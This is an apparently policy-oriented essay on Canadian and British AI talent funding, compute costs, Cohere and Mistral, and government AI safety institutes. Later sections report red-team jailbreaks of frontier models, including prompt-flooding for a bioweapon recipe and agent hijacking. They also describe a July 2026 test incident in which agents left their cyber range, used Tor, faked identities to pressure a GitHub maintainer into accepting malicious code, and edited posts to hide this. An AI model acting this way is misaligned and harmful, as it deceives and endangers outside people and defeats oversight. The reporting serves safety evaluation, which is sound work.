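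When domestic AI firms succeed, the gains can also go abroad. ISED's evaluators found that many Canadian AI firms sell their intellectual property or move away, and that American companies dominate the acquisitions. Element AI, which Bengio co-founded in Montreal in 2016, was once the country's best-known AI start-up. ServiceNow, a California software company, bought it in 2020.

### When professors take industry jobs

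Foreign labs also hire researchers away from universities without moving them to another city. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises a study that linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to census records of their jobs and pay. By 2019, 68 percent worked in industry, up from 48 percent in 2001. The top 1 percent of industry researchers earned $1.94 million a year, compared with $392,000 for the top 1 percent in universities. Departures sped up after 2017, mostly because young researchers were leaving for large, established firms.

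A professor who leaves stops teaching, so Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, tested whether universities that lost more AI professors later produced fewer founders of AI start-ups. They counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities fully or partly between 2004 and 2018, 149 to join companies and 62 to found their own. They then followed 504 graduates of 84 universities who had founded AI start-ups.

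A one-standard-deviation increase in departures of tenured professors was associated with nearly 5 percent fewer startup founders among students who graduated four to six years later. Those who did start companies raised about 20 percent, or $1.66 million, less early funding. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect, and neither did departures of untenured staff. The effect was strongest for professors of deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, and at leading universities.

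Gofman and Jin think that students learned less because the professors had gone before they enrolled. They tested several rival explanations:

- The best students might have chosen other universities. But winners of prestigious AI fellowships enrolled for doctorates at the affected universities as often as before.
- Something might have gone wrong in the local economy. But 87 percent of the founders set up their companies in a different city from their university.
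- The university as a whole might have been in decline. But its graduates founded as many software and internet companies outside AI as before.
- Professors might have hired their best students, who would otherwise have become founders. But that should show up most strongly among students the professors had taught, and those students showed no effect.

These checks are better than most, but the study still leaves room for doubt. The explanation about timing fits doctoral students, who typically spend five years or more at a university, but it fits master's students badly. A student on a two-year course would never have met a professor who left three years before the student graduated, yet departures in that window had no effect. The study also tests several windows and several types of professor, which makes it more likely that one combination looks significant by chance.

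The effect on the number of founders is also small in absolute terms. The 84 universities produced 504 founders over nine years, or about two per university every three years. A 5 percent drop means each university loses about one AI founder every 30 years. The loss of funding is larger, but the affected start-ups may be anywhere in the world.

The founders' moves matter most for a national government. If seven in eight founders leave their university's city, a country could keep all its professors and still have their students start companies elsewhere. The study doesn't report how many founders moved abroad.

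Foreign labs in Canada also drew professors away less completely than the term "brain drain" suggests. Sutton, Bowling, Pilarski and Pineau kept their university posts and continued to supervise students while they worked for DeepMind or Facebook. Gofman and Jin's average combines partial and full departures, so it doesn't show whether keeping a university post reduces the harm. It probably does if the professor still meets students. A government that funds a chair could reasonably require a minimum amount of teaching.

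### Labs that publish less

Most arguments for spillovers assume that researchers talk and publish. The Becker Friedman Institute reports that researchers who moved permanently from a university to industry wrote 65 percent fewer papers a year than similar people who changed jobs within universities. The movers took out 530 percent more patents, but their chance of patenting anything in a year rose by only six percentage points. Most of them went from publishing regularly to publishing little, without patenting instead.

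The period covered includes years in the 2010s when Google and Facebook let their researchers publish unusually freely, which helped them recruit academics. Google also published the transformer design, which its competitors then used. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and most of its methods, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its reviews of research papers and would hold back strategically important work on generative AI for six months. Industry's share of the most-cited AI papers had already fallen sharply by 2024, according to Stanford's survey. So a researcher who joins a frontier lab now probably disappears from the public record more completely than the 65 percent figure suggests, though nobody has measured by how much.

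Secrecy limits what a local office can share, just as it limits what emigrants can share. An office that publishes little has less reason to write papers with a nearby university, and seminars are less useful when speakers can discuss only old work.

Staff who change jobs still take their skills with them, whatever the lab's publication policy. Li and colleagues found that the pattern of moves between firms was less stable for AI workers than for other workers. In the United States, only 73 percent of the most central firms in the network of AI job moves were still central a year later, compared with 91 percent for other workers, so newer employers can become central. Firms that became more central were worth about 2 percent more the following year. When the firm is a foreign lab's local office, that gain goes to the parent company's shareholders.

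Governments have some control over this channel through employment law. Ontario has banned most non-compete agreements, which stop staff from joining a rival, since October 2021. Britain allows them, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind used them to keep some London staff from joining rivals for up to a year. A researcher who leaves a Toronto lab can start at Cohere the following week, while one who leaves DeepMind in London may have to wait until much of what they know is out of date. For a country that hosts foreign labs, banning non-competes would cost almost nothing and might do more to spread knowledge than another round of grants.

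DeepSeek published its R1 model and a paper on how it trained the model, and other Chinese companies have released strong models for anyone to download. A Canadian student can learn a good deal from these without knowing anyone at the companies. A country therefore depends less on its emigrants and on foreign labs' local offices to learn about methods slightly behind the frontier. It is much harder for outsiders to find out what the leading labs are doing now.

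### Economic gains and influence

The effects described so far are economic gains and losses, not influence over a frontier lab's decisions. A lab brings knowledge and jobs to the host country, but the company can withdraw them, and the host has nothing comparable to take away. If anything, a government that values the lab's presence has a reason to treat the company leniently.

The closure of DeepMind's Edmonton office shows that the company makes the decisions. DeepMind had three well-known professors there, and the province and the federal government were both funding Amii, the local AI institute. In January 2023, the month Alphabet announced 12,000 job cuts, DeepMind closed the office and kept its Canadian work in Toronto and Montreal. If Canadian officials could not influence even the closure of a local office, having the office there probably did not give them a say over what DeepMind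 trained or released.

A 2023 dispute over news supports the same conclusion. Canada passed a law requiring large platforms to pay publishers for news. Meta (formerly Facebook) had run a research lab in Montreal for six years, but it blocked news for its Canadian users rather than pay. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. The dispute had nothing to do with AI, and Meta would have lost little by ignoring its researchers' host country. But the lab evidently gave Canada no useful leverage over the company, and Google paid because of a law covering a market of 40 million people.

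Local offices might still give a country indirect influence. Officials in Ottawa can meet people who understand how frontier labs work, and hire some of them when they leave the labs. But researchers in Montreal who press their company for more caution do so as employees, just as emigrants do. Britain has been in much the same position since the sale of DeepMind.

A country comes closest to gaining influence when a former employee of a foreign lab founds a company at home. Cohere's head office is in Toronto, so Canadian ministers can talk to the people who decide what it builds, and Canadian courts can enforce the law against it. When Pineau moved there from Meta in 2025, Canada also regained someone who had run research for a frontier lab. But Cohere's models are below the frontier, so influence over the company does not yet give Canada influence over frontier AI.

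## Can the researchers who stay build frontier systems at home?

Researchers who stay in their own country can build a frontier system only if they have enough computing power, and they need it for more than the final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* shows that, at a handful of developers, most research compute goes to experiments and other work before that run. A government that keeps its researchers but can't provide the computing power may therefore get much less from them than it paid for.

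### Researchers without compute

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine. In this one, Y is research output, T is the number of researchers and K is the compute they share. The function is an illustration, not an estimate for any country.

Y = (0.5T⁻² + 0.5K⁻²)^(−1/2)

With T = 1 and K = 1, the two inputs are in balance and output is 1. If the country has the same researchers but a tenth of the compute (K = 0.1), output falls to 0.14. At that level, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only about 0.4 percent, because the newcomers share the same limited compute, while doubling the compute raises it by 97 percent.

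In this function, the marginal product of researchers, or the extra output from adding a little more of their labour, is 0.5 × (Y/T)³. It is 0.0014 where K = 0.1 and 0.5 where K = 1, about 360 times as much. An employer with plenty of compute can therefore pay the same person far more and still profit, and the person gets far more done. So a shortage of compute makes researchers less useful at home and gives them a reason to leave.

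All of this depends on the exponent of −2, which makes it hard to replace one input with the other. The usual measure of this is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is one third in the function above. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of either limits what the other can contribute, while above 1 they are substitutes, and more of one can largely make up for less of the other.

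Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff in those years, and they measured how much the labs increased compute per employee in response. The increase was large, giving a σ of 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are substitutes.

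Their second version counts how many experiments near the size of the leading models a lab can afford. Compute got cheaper, but the leading models grew so quickly that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ was −0.10. Theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more experiments.

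Putting the first estimate into the illustration shows how much is at stake for a country with T = 1 and K = 0.1.

| | σ = 1/3 | σ = 2.58 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain in output from doubling researchers | 0.4% | 78% |
| Gain in output from doubling compute | 97% | 17% |
| Marginal product of researchers where K = 1, compared with K = 0.1 | 359 times | 1.35 times |

If the right-hand column is correct, funding researchers is a sensible way to catch up, and they have little reason to leave in search of compute. If the left-hand column is closer to the truth, funding talent without compute does almost nothing to help a country build models.

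The data can't settle which result is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each lab in each year, and the headcounts mix researchers with product staff. Labs don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a bigger problem for the second version, because it makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every lab in every year. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two results, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a later paper they co-wrote, still lists experimental compute only as a potential bottleneck.

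A country that wants to lead seems to need a lot of compute for its researchers, because some improvements only show their value at scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, which brings large gains with a lot of training compute and fairly small ones with little. A team on a small cluster could invent something like it and not notice how good it was.

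The first version looks more plausible for a country that is content to follow. In April 2026 the three leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were all Chinese, and Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months this year. Chinese developers have worked with much smaller budgets. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, while Anthropic spent $4.1 billion over the full year. Skilled people can evidently make up for a lot of missing compute when others have already shown what works.

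### The price of a frontier project

American private investment in AI was nearly $286 billion in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, as reported by Brookings. That was 23 times the Chinese figure, which leaves out much state-directed money. Individual companies now spend on a similar scale to governments. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

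Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of what it would take to join them. He wrote it just after the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models. He imagines the European Union, Canada and Australia founding a joint company, with Britain, Japan and South Korea invited to join later, and puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years.

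| Item | Cost (US$ billion) |
| --- | --- |
| About 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, and data centres to hold them | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and payments to keep voters and industry on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying up existing companies' teams and technology | 25 |
| Renting compute until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| AI coding agents from American labs | 3 |

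Leicht says he is no expert on chips or data centres and that his estimates could be far off, though he trusts their order of magnitude. He attributes about two-thirds of the cost to compute and energy and only 13 percent to staff, but the staff budget is still very large by the standards of talent policy. It assumes about 150 senior researchers paid $5–8 million a year each. Canada's annual funding for CIFAR's chairs, research and training would cover two or three of them.

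Countries could afford the project on paper. If the three founding members split the cost by the size of their economies, Canada would pay a little under a tenth, or around $45 billion. But Leicht said in a June 2026 interview with Reed (2026) that each six months of delay would add about $100 billion, which would bring the total to about $600 billion now. Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending quadruples every year. If that continued, its annual rate would pass the project's average compute budget of about $80 billion a year in early 2027, although Anthropic also has to serve paying customers, which the project mostly would not do at first.

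Money would not be enough to build frontier systems at home, because the chips are American. A government that restricts exports of its best AI models has little reason to let allies buy the hardware to train their own.

### Whether to build at all

Leicht doesn't expect anyone to fund his project. He recommends that most countries import frontier AI, on terms that would depend on what they have to bargain with. In *Import Imperatives*, he gives two main reasons for not building it. First, middle powers are too far behind to catch up, since even their most ambitious plans would only match the capacity America had a year earlier. Second, he doubts that a new method would close the gap, because the search for new methods also benefits from scale and the large labs have repeatedly found them first.

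His second reason is political. A national champion that falls behind fails slowly, and ministers who have paid for it are reluctant to admit the mistake. They may then push hospitals, schools and companies to use its inferior products. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

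The strongest argument for building also comes from Leicht. If frontier systems give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and Washington is willing to withhold them, then any country without its own system depends on those that have one, and building one is worth almost any price. The events of June 2026 made it much easier to believe that Washington is willing to do this. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, similarly argues that democracies should stop renting critical AI from a few foreign suppliers. He has an interest in saying so, since Cohere sells the alternative, but Fortune (2026) supports part of his premise with Epoch AI's figure that the United States and China hold 90 percent of the world's computing power.

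Leicht rejects the middle course of paying for a "fast follower", a company that stays some months behind the frontier by copying what works. He argues that if Washington restricts access to the best models, a second-rate one is no substitute, and the follower will also find it harder to copy models it can't see. If Washington doesn't restrict access, the country could have bought better models. A reply by guywj in *The Future's Not Set* praises Leicht's essay but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing.

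The dilemma leaves out the most likely problem, a partial or brief loss of access. A tax office that loses its supplier needs a model that works the next morning, even if it isn't the best one. Leicht allows for this in *Import Imperatives*, suggesting that European allies could share a company like Mistral as a fallback. A better objection to a national fast follower is that Chinese open-weight models already do the job for free. But their makers could stop releasing them, and many governments would hesitate to use them for sensitive work. A domestic company below the frontier is therefore useful as insurance, and a government should spend only what that protection is worth.

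### Element AI, Cohere and Mistral

Yoshua Bengio's co-founders at Element AI included his former doctoral student Nicolas Chapados. The company raised about $250 million in two rounds, and Quebec's public pension fund and the provincial government joined the second. It had very few products. It sold AI tools and advice to banks, insurers and other large firms, and never tried to train the kind of general-purpose model that now defines the frontier. The American company ServiceNow bought it in 2020, and The Globe and Mail reported a price of $230 million, less than Element AI had raised. ServiceNow wanted the people and wound down most of the customer contracts. Many of the researchers stayed in Canada, and ServiceNow kept a research group in Montreal that later helped lead the open project behind StarCoder, a model that writes computer code.

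Cohere has lasted longer and has stayed Canadian. Its founders, Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang, all studied computer science at the University of Toronto, according to the university's *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni* (2026). Gomez co-wrote Google's transformer paper in the same year that Ottawa announced its AI strategy, so the strategy didn't train him, though it may have made Toronto a better place to hire.

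Cohere's value roughly tripled in a year. In September 2026 it agreed to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German developer, and to run the combined firm from Toronto and Berlin if regulators approve (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). Aleph Alpha was once Germany's hope for a frontier lab but has since moved from building frontier models to making software that helps organisations use AI. In October Cohere announced a funding round of up to C$7 billion (about $5 billion) that would value it at C$35.7 billion. The lead investors are companies of Schwarz Group, a German retailer, and the others include Nvidia, Bell and the Canadian government (Dina, 2026, *‘Frontier fatalism’*).

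Ottawa's share is up to C$1.6 billion, probably its largest ever purchase of equity in a single private technology company, according to Scott (2026), in *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve*. It would buy about 4.5 percent. That is far from control, so the government's hold on the company lies mostly in the conditions. In Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), these include:

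- at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- at least C$1.7 billion of new computing infrastructure in the country by the same year
- Canadian incorporation and a Canadian headquarters
- continued work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute

The government will pay in stages and check progress. Scott found that venture capitalists still had questions about the milestones and what control the deal gives Ottawa.

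These terms cover jobs, location and safety. They will probably keep Cohere in Canada, but they won't enable it to build frontier systems. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, the whole C$7 billion would pay for about six and a half weeks of compute and infrastructure, and the C$1.7 billion for about 11 days.

Cohere's models are behind the frontier. In May 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the company's new Command A+ a score of 37 on its index, which combines several benchmarks (*Cohere launches open weights model Command A+*, 2026). That was level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model that Anthropic had released the previous October. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the index with 60, and the best open-weight models had 54 (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2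 Astra, so the gap is probably wider now.

The raw score is a little unfair to Cohere, which sells to banks and governments that want to run AI on their own machines. Its Command A+ model came first on a test of how rarely a model gives a false answer when it doesn't know the right one, though it answered only 9 percent of the questions correctly. Cohere's recurring revenue grew by more than 165 percent in the year to September 2026. It is a good business and may be a useful fallback for the Canadian state, but it gives frontier labs little reason to change their behaviour.

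Mistral is the closest thing Europe has to a frontier lab. Its three founders took their first degrees and doctorates in France, then worked for American-owned labs, Arthur Mensch at DeepMind and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix at Meta's research lab in Paris. They left to start the company in 2023, and enough of their colleagues followed that SemiAnalysis writes of a "Mistral exodus" from Meta. Meta's Paris lab, which a critic could have called a drain on French universities, had trained some of the staff of France's national champion.

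In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder, with a stake of about 11 percent. A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. American venture funds and Nvidia also own shares, so Mistral's ownership is less European than its reputation suggests. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, but none was among the three leading open-weight models in April 2026, all of which scored at least 52 on Artificial Analysis's index. Leicht concludes that neither Mistral nor Cohere has come close to the frontier.

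He also thinks many top researchers see these companies as failures and won't join an attempt to continue them, so his project would buy their teams and technology but drop the brands. If he is right, a government that spends a modest sum on a national champion could later find it harder to attract the people it needs for something more ambitious.

### When AI does more of the research

AI agents now write much of the code at frontier labs, and Leicht told Reed that they already make up much of the labs' talent base. This could make human researchers less valuable, since agents can do their work, or more valuable, since each person can direct many agents. The net effect depends on how much of the work AI can do.

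*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many complementary tasks, so a shortfall in any one holds back the whole. Greater efficiency gets more AI labour out of the same chips, which raises the value of human labour because the tasks only people can do become the bottleneck. As AI becomes more capable, fewer such tasks remain, and the value of human labour eventually falls.

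The table uses invented numbers in a simple version of this model, with σ again at one third. It shows how much output one more researcher adds, on a scale where a researcher working without AI produces 1. For each person on staff, the rich lab has AI labour equal to 100 researchers and the poor lab has AI labour equal to one.

| Share of tasks AI can do | One more researcher at the rich lab | One more researcher at the poor lab |
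| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 28 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At the rich lab, researchers become very valuable as AI takes over most of the work, because they can concentrate on the last tenth. Their value collapses once almost nothing is left that only they can do. At the poor lab, researchers never become more valuable, because there is too little AI labour and they still have to do tasks that machines could handle. So automation would first make labs with plenty of compute more attractive to researchers and then, at some point, end that attraction.

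The evidence suggests that AI research is still some way from the last row. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress in AI would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9 percent since coding agents appeared and is rising. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the important findings.

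Choosing which experiments to run, a skill researchers call taste, may be among the last research tasks to be automated. Researchers probably differ more in taste than in how fast they write code, so automation should raise the value of the few best researchers for longer than it raises anyone else's. Leicht already budgets about $360 million over four years for each of his seven founders, against about $13 million for an ordinary member of the technical staff.

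This is a problem for governments that fund many doctorates, because a student who starts in 2026 will finish around 2031, and AI is replacing ordinary technical skill first. Funding a few exceptional scientists fits the forecast better, but they also gain most by moving to a lab with more compute. A country could try to compensate by renting AI labour from abroad, as Leicht's project would by spending $3 billion on coding agents. But it would be renting from the labs it hoped to catch, and Anthropic already limits how its most advanced models can be used to build rival ones.

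## Did the money build safety expertise that governments can use?

Researchers who can't build a frontier system at home may still be able to inspect one. To make use of them, a government needs safety capacity, meaning people and institutions that can test advanced AI systems and judge their risks independently of the developer. Britain appears to have built more of this capacity than any other middle power, largely by hiring people who had already worked at frontier labs or leading universities. It is harder to trace how much the older spending on doctorates and professorships contributed.

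### What inspecting a model takes

Much of the work is red teaming, in which staff try to make a model misbehave before a real attacker does. For *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times reporter watched four experts at Britain's AI Security Institute ask a chatbot how to make a biological weapon. The chatbot refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

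Testers also need computing power, because a model that fails once may succeed on a later try. If it has a probability p of completing a task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model can carry out a certain cyberattack 2 percent of the time. Ten attempts would have an 18 percent chance of producing at least one success, and 100 attempts would have an 87 percent chance. A tester who could afford only ten would usually conclude that the model can't do it. The British institute warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

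The third requirement is access to the models. Labs often add classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests. If a filter blocks a request, testers can't tell whether the model could have carried it out, so they need a version with the filters switched off. They also need it before release, while the lab can still easily make changes.

Finally, somebody has to act on the test results. A drug regulator can refuse to license a drug, but a testing body without such powers can only tell the company its findings, publish them, or advise ministers and security agencies.

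### Britain's AI Security Institute

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, how quickly their systems were improving. Sunak announced the institute that November. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute.

The institute (AISI) has £66 million a year (about $88 million), about five times what Canada gives CIFAR each year for its AI chairs, research and training. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, so its budget is at most £660,000 for each of them. That is several times the highest ordinary salary, so much of the money must go on computing, grants and other staff. AISI also has priority access to public computers that cost more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised another £120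 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000). Many turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies, and some call the job a "tour of duty". Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs the institute, sold his early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The New York Times reported that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion.

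The government had to make exceptions to its own rules to pay even this much. AISI adds a "technical talent allowance" to the basic civil service salary. It can also hire almost any nationality for technical jobs, which is unusual for a government body that works with intelligence agencies. Its red team leader, Xander Davies, is an American who came from Harvard.

Its best-known leaders came from a small number of places.

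| Person | Post at the institute | Earlier employer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist | OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | OpenAI |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | Google DeepMind, University of Oxford |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | University of Oxford |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |

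Irving and Gal no longer hold their posts. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* interpreted Beaumont's appointment as a turn towards national security, but the appointment was temporary. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government named Henry de Zoete, a technology adviser who had helped set up the institute, as director.

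### Which models, and on what terms

DSIT, the science department that houses the institute, says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers. The companies signed these agreements voluntarily. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes OpenAI's agreements as voluntary, and Anthropic lists the institute's testing under its own *Voluntary commitments*.

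The institute gets some models before release and can switch off their classifiers. Labs have also given it prototypes of safeguards. According to The New York Times, it doesn't learn how labs train their top models, but the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both accounts could be right if the access covers how labs make models safe but not how they make them capable. The institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders can check only some of what it has achieved.

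The clearest sign of the institute's standing came in April 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability, and the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. Around the same time, it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network much faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours.

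### What the labs changed

The institute says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and there is good evidence that labs fix some of them. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic let British and American government testers attack several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard its models against misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the testers with findings that led to stronger defences. One was a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for almost any request. Anthropic responded by redesigning part of the system instead of just blocking that jailbreak.

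OpenAI worked with the institute from May to August 2025 to stop GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent from helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards and models without guardrails, according to the security news site CyberScoop. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes.

These accounts come from companies that benefit from appearing cooperative, and they rarely show what a lab would have done without the testers. CyberScoop describes an exception. American government testers found vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI's engineers at first thought were useless to an attacker. The testers combined them with a known hijacking technique and took over another user's agent in half of their attempts. Dahl's p₂, the probability that the lab would have acted anyway, was probably low in this case, because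 the engineers who would have fixed the flaws had already dismissed them. NIST, which houses the American centre, describes the work as a partnership with the British institute, so Britain deserves some of the credit.

The institute has also influenced what labs promise. In his first few days there, Irving helped with the technical wording of the commitments that 16 companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. The companies agreed to set risk limits and not to develop or deploy any model they couldn't keep within them, according to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network, tech firms promise to keep models in check*. But the commitments are voluntary, and nobody knows how different the text would have been without him.

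### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent had been trying to slip malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains how this happened.

The institute compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to break into. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately left the internet connection open, and switched off the developers' classifiers. In ten runs, an agent acted against people or systems outside the test.

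| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of them to approve its code. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real harm.

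The runs were not independent, so the table may exaggerate how much worse Mythos 5 did than the other models. One agent left public notes, accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view. One agent's persistence may therefore explain much of what happened in the nine Mythos 5 runs.

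The institute accepts part of the blame. Some prompts contained mistakes that made the task look impossible without leaving the range, and nobody had told the agents not to use the open internet against real people. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The institute can't yet tell to what extent they believed they were still in a simulation.

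The incident is weaker evidence of influence over labs than it looks, because the changes the institute describes are to its own practice, including tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task is solvable. The incident did affect disclosure. The institute made the behaviour of two named models public, and OpenAI published its own account. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that, on the same day, OpenAI revealed that a model had broken into a real website during tests by a private firm, Irregular. But both labs had already reported similar incidents, so they might well have disclosed these too.

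The incident also shows how much a testing body can get wrong. A lab that hands over a model with its filters off trusts the tester to contain it, and an institute with less capable staff might not have noticed the traffic or shut down every run within an hour.

### Influence on ministers

The institute's influence on the British government is easier to see. It wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026, and No 10 published the letter the next day. The same day, Burnham warned that AI could advance faster than people can control it, and cited the institute's finding that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to improve themselves, had sped up sharply in recent months (AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can control it* (2026)).

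Cases where such advice changed what a lab or the US government did are harder to find. The nearest candidate is a set of rules for vetting models that the Trump administration was considering, according to a May 2026 New York Times report. The rules had some similarities to the British approach, but that alone doesn't show that Britain influenced them, since there are only so many ways to test a model before release.

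### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The Canadian government announced its own AI safety institute in November 2024, with an initial budget of C$50 million over five years. The institute is part of ISED, the department that also oversees the talent strategy, and draws on the National Research Council for government projects and on CIFAR for outside research. In its June 2026 strategy, the government promised C$50 million more to track risks, do technical research and evaluate models openly. The British institute spends that much in about five and a half months. On the day the strategy was launched, Ha (2026) reported in *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* that it contained little detail on how it would protect Canadians from AI's harms.

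CIFAR runs the research side like its other grants. It made its first AI safety awards in June 2025. In November 2025 it launched two research networks, one on fake evidence in the courts and one on linguistic inequality, according to CIFAR's *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*. Both are reasonable subjects for public research, but neither requires access to an unreleased frontier model.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute lists joint testing with foreign counterparts and guidance for developers among its activities, but not testing models before release. Canada did gain access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in June 2026, when the company expanded access from about 50 organisations to roughly 200. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reports that the access went to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency.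 Anthropic had announced the model two months earlier, so the access let Canada use it, probably for defence, but not change it.

The Canadian government seems to have known from the start that it would need help. At the Seoul summit, it agreed with Britain that the two institutes would exchange staff and that Canadians could use British computers. This is sensible for a small institute, but it leaves Canada relying on Britain for compute and on the labs for models. In its new strategy, Canada promises to work with frontier companies to protect people and critical systems, but it doesn't explain what the companies would provide.

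### LawZero

LawZero, Canada's most ambitious AI safety organisation, is private. Yoshua Bengio founded it in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philanthropic fund Schmidt Sciences. Mila, the institute Bengio had built with public support, helped start it. Bengio gave up leading Mila's research to run LawZero, which left that post open when Hugo Larochelle left Google.

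LawZero does research of its own and doesn't inspect other people's models. Bengio thinks that the main danger comes from agents, systems that pursue goals in the world, and wants to build a "Scientist AI" that only explains and predicts. One use would be as a guardrail for somebody else's agent. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and blocks it if the estimate is above a set threshold:

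block the action if P(harm | action, context) > threshold

One objection is that the guardrail has to predict the consequences of an action about as well as the agent does, and training a system that good may take frontier-scale compute. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, $30 million would last less than seven hours. Bengio replies, in part, that the method can build on existing models. People might also turn a good enough predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what action would achieve a goal.

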